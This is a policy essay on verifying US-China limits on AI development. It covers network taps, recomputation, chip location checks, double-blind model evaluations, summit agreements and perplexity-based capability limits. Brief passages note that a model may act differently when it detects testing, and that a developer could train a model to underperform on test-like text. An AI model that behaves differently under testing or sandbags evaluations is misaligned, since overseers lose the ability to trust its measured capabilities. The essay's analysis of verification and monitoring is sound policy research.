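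Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind one of the warhead tests, could eventually replace the sealed room, so that the prover's data would never enter anyone else's computer. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But the verifier would need proofs for only a sample of the work. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in the fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the work was illicit. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many chips. These figures are estimates for models that the method can handle, and existing proofs do not exactly reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

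### Hidden sites and chip location

These calculations assume that the system records every piece of work. An undeclared data centre has no taps, so none of its work can enter the sample. If a state does all its illicit work there, p is zero in the records the verifier sees, and the formula gives a zero chance of detection no matter how many items the verifier checks.

The verifier therefore needs another way to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction and having inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample. Chips already in circulation are a problem for this method. By one estimate, NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If inspectors could account for all but 1 per cent of them, nearly 40,000 would still be missing, several times the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

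Satellites can help inspectors find suspicious buildings, especially with infrared cameras that detect waste heat. But a state can put a data centre underground or inside another kind of facility, or spread training across many smaller sites. It could also hide chips in a secret room at a declared site. To prevent this, inspectors could check building plans and visit during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Every method of concealment requires builders, suppliers and technicians, so whistleblowers and spies may be more useful than electronic monitoring for detecting it.

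Chip location checks address part of the verification problem by showing that a chip is within a certain distance of a server at a known place. The server can send the chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, then time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 200 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. Network delays make a chip look farther away than it is. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

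A location check can often show that a chip is in the right region, but it cannot identify the building, and it may be inconclusive near a border. It also depends on a key inside the chip staying secret, because anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else. A chip that stops answering may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or switched off. Older chips may lack the features the check needs. Even an exact location would not show whether a chip was training a model or running one.

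### What engineers have built

The most complete demonstrations have tested how outsiders can evaluate an AI model without seeing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used a secure enclave on a single NVIDIA H100. A secure enclave is a protected mode of a chip that keeps data hidden during processing and produces a signed statement of which software ran. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied the test questions.

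Neither side risked real secrets, because GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent almost all the rest preparing and approving the test. The trial did not resolve how to hide a model's architecture or how to prevent leaks when many chips work together.

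In August 2026 Google DeepMind reported a trial that used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model and Google could not see the questions.

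The trial is good evidence that a company will let outsiders test a commercial model if the equipment protects its secrets, but weaker evidence that rivals could verify a treaty this way. All the participants wanted the test to succeed, and they relied on the security of commercial chips and Google's own cloud. A government that distrusted the manufacturer would have little reason to believe the chip's signed statement. The trial also could not show that Google was running the same model for its customers, or that it had no undeclared models.

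*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving which model is running is achievable with current methods and commercially useful. It adds that secure enclaves generally do not suit the largest models and give limited protection against someone with physical access and good equipment.

Recomputation and its supporting methods have produced laboratory results. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes the problem of small numerical differences. Hausenloy and Li demonstrated an AI inspector that used readings of chips' power use, memory, temperature and activity to judge whether the chips were training or running a model and how large the model was. Amodo has begun experiments on memory wiping, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for samples back, to show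 that no room is left for anything hidden. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks.

In summer 2026, Amodo said it was building a pilot recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It gave no results or costs. The pilot could show that taps and recomputation work together on real equipment, but one rack will not show whether they work in a large training cluster.

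The published costs are estimates. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the cost of tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's upfront cost, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. This excludes the sealed computers, the guards and the much harder job of tapping the connections inside the data centre. Cankaya's target for the complete system is a cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent, with installation in weeks or months.

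The field most needs people to try to defeat a complete system. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, sets out an 18-month plan to do this. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that uses the servers for its own work. The equipment will check where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded.

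The institute will also run the attacks. It writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails. This makes the test more credible than a demonstration by the manufacturer, although the attackers may have less skill and money than a major state. Lucid wants to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error would equal 10,000 chips, so the estimate alone could not rule out large-scale cheating.

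Even a complete success would not validate Cankaya's design, because Lucid's first version relies partly on security features in the chips to identify the model, and rival states may not trust those features. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation for later attacks. It acknowledges that its system is not ready for a treaty and cannot detect computing at undeclared sites, and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid also reports that Amodo, in grading progress across the field, found that basic algorithms had advanced well, but that work on securing the recomputation servers, checking the installation of taps and arranging physical security was behind schedule, and attacks on recomputation systems had not begun.

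Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on tamper-resistant hardware that could enforce rules on AI chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for related work announced in 2025. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is less than the Berkner panel requested for a single year of seismology in 1959.

Until these methods are ready, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any group of chips if the treaty's technical body could not be sure what the chips were doing. Inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that the chips stayed off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what running chips are computing, but switching them off would also stop permitted uses, such as running existing chatbots.

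## Whether working AI verification would bring an agreement

Suppose engineers could show, in a working data centre, that network taps, recomputation and inspections catch large-scale cheating. Whether the United States and China would then agree to limit AI depends on what is stopping them today, and people who want an agreement disagree about that.

### Technology or political will

*Verification for International AI Governance*, from a group at Oxford, treats the ability to check compliance as a major constraint. It predicts that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install purpose-built monitoring devices and set up a data centre that both sides trust to run the checks. By contrast, it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

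Ben Harack, the group's lead author, thinks work can start with products already on sale. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that the protected modes of commercial chips are probably good enough for checking commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them against American or Chinese hackers. Harack also expects companies and their customers to want verification for their own reasons, such as proving which model is answering them or that nobody is copying their data. If so, they could pay for much of the technology before any government decides it wants a treaty. This is a good reason to build the equipment before governments negotiate, but it does not show that they would sign an agreement once the equipment existed.

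Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put more weight on political will. They argued in 2024 that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of their work describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and leave cameras behind, in an arrangement like the START missile inspections. Governments could begin this almost immediately. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, because large training runs must move data between chips very fast. MIRI believes building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has reason to accept a cruder and more intrusive system than most governments would.

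A simple sum shows how far technology can make up for a lack of will. Let R be what a government thinks its rival's restraint is worth, p the chance that this restraint is real, L what the government loses by restraining itself, and W the cost of being watched. An agreement is worth signing if

pR − L − W > 0

Suppose R is 10 and L is 6. With poor monitoring, p might be 0.5 and W might be 2, so the total is −3. Equipment that raises p to 0.9 and cuts W to 1 brings the total to +2, so a demonstration could produce an agreement. But if L is 12, even perfect monitoring that reveals no secrets leaves the total at −2. Engineers can change p and W, but changing R or L requires changing a government's mind about how dangerous AI is or how much it would gain by winning the race.

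The Oxford group's hopes make sense if L is already smaller than R. MIRI thinks that R is enormous and that leaders don't yet understand this, so its plan depends on persuading them.

Daley doubts that the leading country will see it this way. If a big enough lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would lose by revealing what it is doing, although a country that expected to fall behind might welcome the exchange. Daley thinks verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, so he examines a weaker bargain. Both countries would declare any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it, but they could build what they like. A government might accept this if it expected its rival to keep up anyway and wanted to avoid expensive surprises.

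### What the nuclear models can support

Amodo, the hardware firm, offers Project Vela and the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI. Vela led the United States to relax its terms for a full test ban in 1962, but it and the Soviet Union still failed to agree on one. The 1988 experiment helped bring a treaty into force, but both leaders had already agreed they wanted to ratify it. In both cases, the engineers knew which rule they were helping to enforce.

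AI engineers do not yet know which rules they will have to verify. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims they most need to check, such as that a group of chips is only running models, that an AI company's internal research uses a particular model which has passed safety tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Each would need somewhat different equipment. The firm's stated goal is "radical optionality", meaning tools ready for several possible rules. History supports this goal better than it supports the claim that verification technology "enabled" nuclear agreements. Daley argues that joint testing can come before a political agreement, citing the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismic trials began long before governments negotiated a complete test ban, but warns that AI cannot wait two decades.

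A deeper weakness of the comparison with nuclear testing is that the computing used to train a model has no fixed relation to what the model can do. Seismologists can estimate an explosion's yield because physics links it to the size of the seismic waves, but the capability developers get from a given amount of training compute changes as algorithms improve. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without any new training. Daley therefore describes training compute as a workable warning sign but not a permanent measure of capability.

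An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas a nuclear explosion produces the same seismic waves whether or not anyone is monitoring it. This affects checks on a model's behaviour much more than checks on the number of chips or the amount of computing, which are physical quantities. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for limits on hardware than for limits on what a model can do or tends to do.

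Better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, according to Daley, because the AI tools that find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing for a war. The inspected country also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records in ten years, with better tools. It responds by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which bring back the fear of spying.

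Daley's remedy is to build systems that let the inspected party confirm exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work against a hostile state across a whole treaty.

### Chinese views and a joint paper

Some Chinese scholars also want to build verification tools first. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust. Dong points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismometers, satellites and inspections and did not wait for trust. SALT I supports the point about trust, since the United States and the Soviet Union verified it with satellites and without inspections, but both also had political reasons to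 want the agreement.

Dong wants independent testers to check models before release for dangerous abilities, including writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders check these records without seeing the model's parameters or training data. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would decide together what to test and what evidence to require.

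This programme would verify how developers test and use their models. It includes no limit on how fast or how far anyone develops AI, so it would not bring about the slowdown that MIRI wants, even if an American official accepted all of it.

Dong also explains why Beijing distrusts American proposals. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected institutions early access to its Mythos model, which it considered too risky for immediate general release. Dong argues that access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have come to serve American industrial policy. Beijing sees a testing system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong concedes that Washington, in turn, gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check.

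Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, reaches a similar conclusion from the American side. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* proposes a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. According to another commentary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the two countries are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, and leaders of AI laboratories in both have begun to talk more openly about preparing for much more capable systems.

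On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western specialists together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its 12 authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The paper draws on earlier cooperation between the two countries, then examines how to turn a broad aim into a specific claim that somebody can check. For example, inspectors cannot find out whether AI "remains under human control" by inspecting a data centre, but they might be able to check whether a machine ran any model that was not on an approved list.

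The paper sorts the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, these rely on people and institutions, on cryptographic evidence, and on the computing hardware itself. Shih and colleagues regard them as complementary, so a weakness in one would not necessarily defeat the whole system. They also consider how the two countries could do research that both would trust, because a device developed by one side alone would face the same suspicions that troubled the designers of warhead inspections.

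They claim only that verification "could expand the scope for cooperation" between countries that already share safety commitments, and that dialogue now could prepare those countries for more capable systems that need stronger measures. They say the methods are at different stages of development, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of officials and industry.

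The closest precedent is the 1962 proposal for sealed seismic stations, which also came from scientists on both sides. The Soviet government took up the idea within months, but used it to argue that inspections were unnecessary. Joint work by scholars can give governments an option that neither would have proposed itself, but it has much less influence over how they use that option.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

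The two governments have talked about AI at three summits in 2026, but none of the terms they have announced limits AI development or provides for verification.

| Date | What was agreed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments |
| May 2026 | To begin an official dialogue on AI | A formal announcement by Beijing and remarks by the US Treasury secretary |
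| September 2026 | To hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents | Published texts from both governments |
| November 2026 | Humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI | An interview with the US Treasury secretary |

President Biden and Xi Jinping made the promise about nuclear weapons. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* said that China had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement. It expected disputes over access, verification and relative advantage to make the talks fragile.

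On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The US also kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that the experts they consulted saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity but expected mistrust to get in the way.

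Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed on the channel and a continuing dialogue. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The published texts do not define an incident, and they use different names for the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout.

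The latest commitment is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua is more general. In it, Xi calls for AI always to remain under human control and for closer coordination on AI's security risks, but there is no mention of a military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

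This promise would be extremely hard to verify. From outside, an attack that an officer approved looks the same as one that a computer launched, and even a recording of the officer pressing a button would not show whether he or she had considered the decision. The governments could announce it anyway because neither has to give up a weapon, a chip or a training run, and both have their own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war. States evidently do not need verification for every promise about AI, but they are more likely to insist on it when keeping the promise would mean giving up something valuable.

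Some American analysts would build on these exchanges without seeking limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, recommends "safety in parallel," in which each country would improve its own safeguards and share selected information with the other about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. This needs almost no verification because each country can test the other's warnings and methods for itself.

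### A location check or a back door?

The United States and China have already had one dispute over a possible monitoring feature in a chip. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July it said it would let sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" security risks in the chip.

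The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either feature, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. David Reber, the company's security chief, wrote the following week that building back doors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

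Lawmakers had indeed called for location checks on AI chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require them on chips covered by export controls. On 23 July, eight days before the summons, the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring such checks to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

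Although a location check alone cannot switch a chip off, a Chinese buyer cannot confirm that an American chip does only what its maker claims. The American proposals were also meant to enforce a policy against China, with no matching check on America's own chips. The regulator may have had other motives, such as wanting to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Its suspicion would still have been reasonable without evidence of a back door, much as the Soviet Union had reason to suspect Western aircraft that were supposed to collect only fallout.

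The episode counts against a treaty based on security features inside American chips, but it does not show that China would reject equipment that both countries had designed and that monitored both equally. Features inside American chips would also cover less and less of China's computing. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they are allowed to buy, as China tried to develop its own. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. If each country ends up running chips made at home, an agreement will need devices that work outside the chip, such as the taps in Cankaya's design.

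The new controls also made Washington's aims less clear. An agreement to limit computing would require Chinese officials to believe that the United States wanted both countries to slow down, but that same week it was trying to slow down only China.

### What should an agreement measure?

Even the American companies that want limits disagree about what to limit. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

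A language model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for each possible next token. If the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next were p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two tokens, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

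Perplexity is appealing because it gives a single number for any language model, however its developers built it. One of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds is that they become looser as algorithms improve. A limit on perplexity would avoid this because it applies to the result of training rather than the amount of hardware.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

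The same seismic magnitude meant different explosive yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Seismologists could calibrate each test site because the rock stayed the same from one test to the next. Two AI models with the same perplexity may likewise differ greatly in what they can do, because their developers trained them differently. But AI companies keep changing their training methods, so any calibration would soon be out of date.

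Even if no one cheats, perplexities can't be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability, but their perplexities are 16 and 4. Inspectors could fix this by measuring prediction per character. Cheating is harder to prevent. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse than it was, and could train it to predict badly on any text that resembled the test. Inspectors would need secret test passages and a way to confirm that they were testing the real model.

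The choice of measure therefore determines which demonstrations are useful. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would need to count chips and find out how much computing they did. For a perplexity limit, they would need access to the model itself, as in Google's trial of evaluations that kept both the model and the questions secret. Network taps could not measure perplexity, but they might help show that the tested model was the one in use. Even a perfect method of monitoring one quantity may not help if governments agree to limit another.

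### Who still needs persuading

Many people inside AI companies already want some form of limit. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down, which is less than asking for a pause. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims. In a follow-up post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but were less sure about other parts of the argument.

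The American public also seems receptive. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was moving too slowly. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

The Trump administration is harder to convince, and its public objections are mostly not about detection. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, supported talks with China but wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Even a perfect monitoring system would not answer either objection. These officials think the United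 States would lose too much by restraining itself, and some of them object to international control in principle.

Officials may be more flexible in private than in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the September talks as going ahead while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Bessent called greater transparency between the two leading AI powers very important. An official who would accept a limit if China could not cheat has little reason to say so before anyone can offer such a limit, so the public record probably understates how many officials a demonstration might persuade. But outsiders cannot tell whether there are enough of them to matter.

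Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to persuade the US government to start with domestic rules. He called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law for leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors.

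Most of this plan needs no new verification technology, because a government can order companies on its own territory to admit evaluators. Sacks's objection is about who would benefit from the rules, which monitoring equipment cannot settle. Foreign competition does matter for the waiting period. If Chinese developers are a year or more behind, the United States could wait 90 days without losing its lead, whether or not China did the same. If they are only a few months behind, the United States would lose much of its lead with each delay, and its government would have good reason to demand a matching and verifiable delay from China. Officials who believe that the American lead is large therefore have less reason than they suppose to reject domestic limits, but also less reason to seek a treaty.

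China's leaders would need to be convinced that an agreement would not keep their country behind. A freeze on both countries' computing would do so permanently, just as the missile freeze that Washington proposed in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind. A common ceiling above China's present level would let it catch up, but the United States would lose its lead. Negotiators would have to find terms that both could accept, perhaps by easing export controls on chips in return for limits on computing. Good monitoring would make such a bargain safer to keep. But Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks, so the two sides have not begun to discuss what might be the most important part of the bargain.

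A demonstration could most influence the security services and companies whose secrets the equipment would handle. They would want to know whether a rival could use it to steal a model or map a military computing network, and engineers can test that directly. In 1988, American and Soviet specialists worked at each other's test sites and learned that they could measure an explosion without revealing the bomb's design. The equivalent for AI would be to let each government's hackers attack the equipment. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what the attackers may do, disclosing who pays for the tests and having independent teams repeat them. A panel with security clearances could handle the most sensitive work and publish only its conclusions.

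There is also a reason to build the equipment before governments want it, which is that political will can appear suddenly, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis, and fade before the equipment is ready. In July 1963, negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union already had the equipment to detect tests in the atmosphere. A serious AI accident might produce a similar opportunity. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that efforts to control AI lack time more than anything else. If governments decided tomorrow to seek a verified limit on data centres, they would still need a few years of serious work, by the Oxford group's estimate, before they could rely on one. Until then they would have to accept the intrusive inspections that MIRI describes, or switch off the chips that nobody could monitor.
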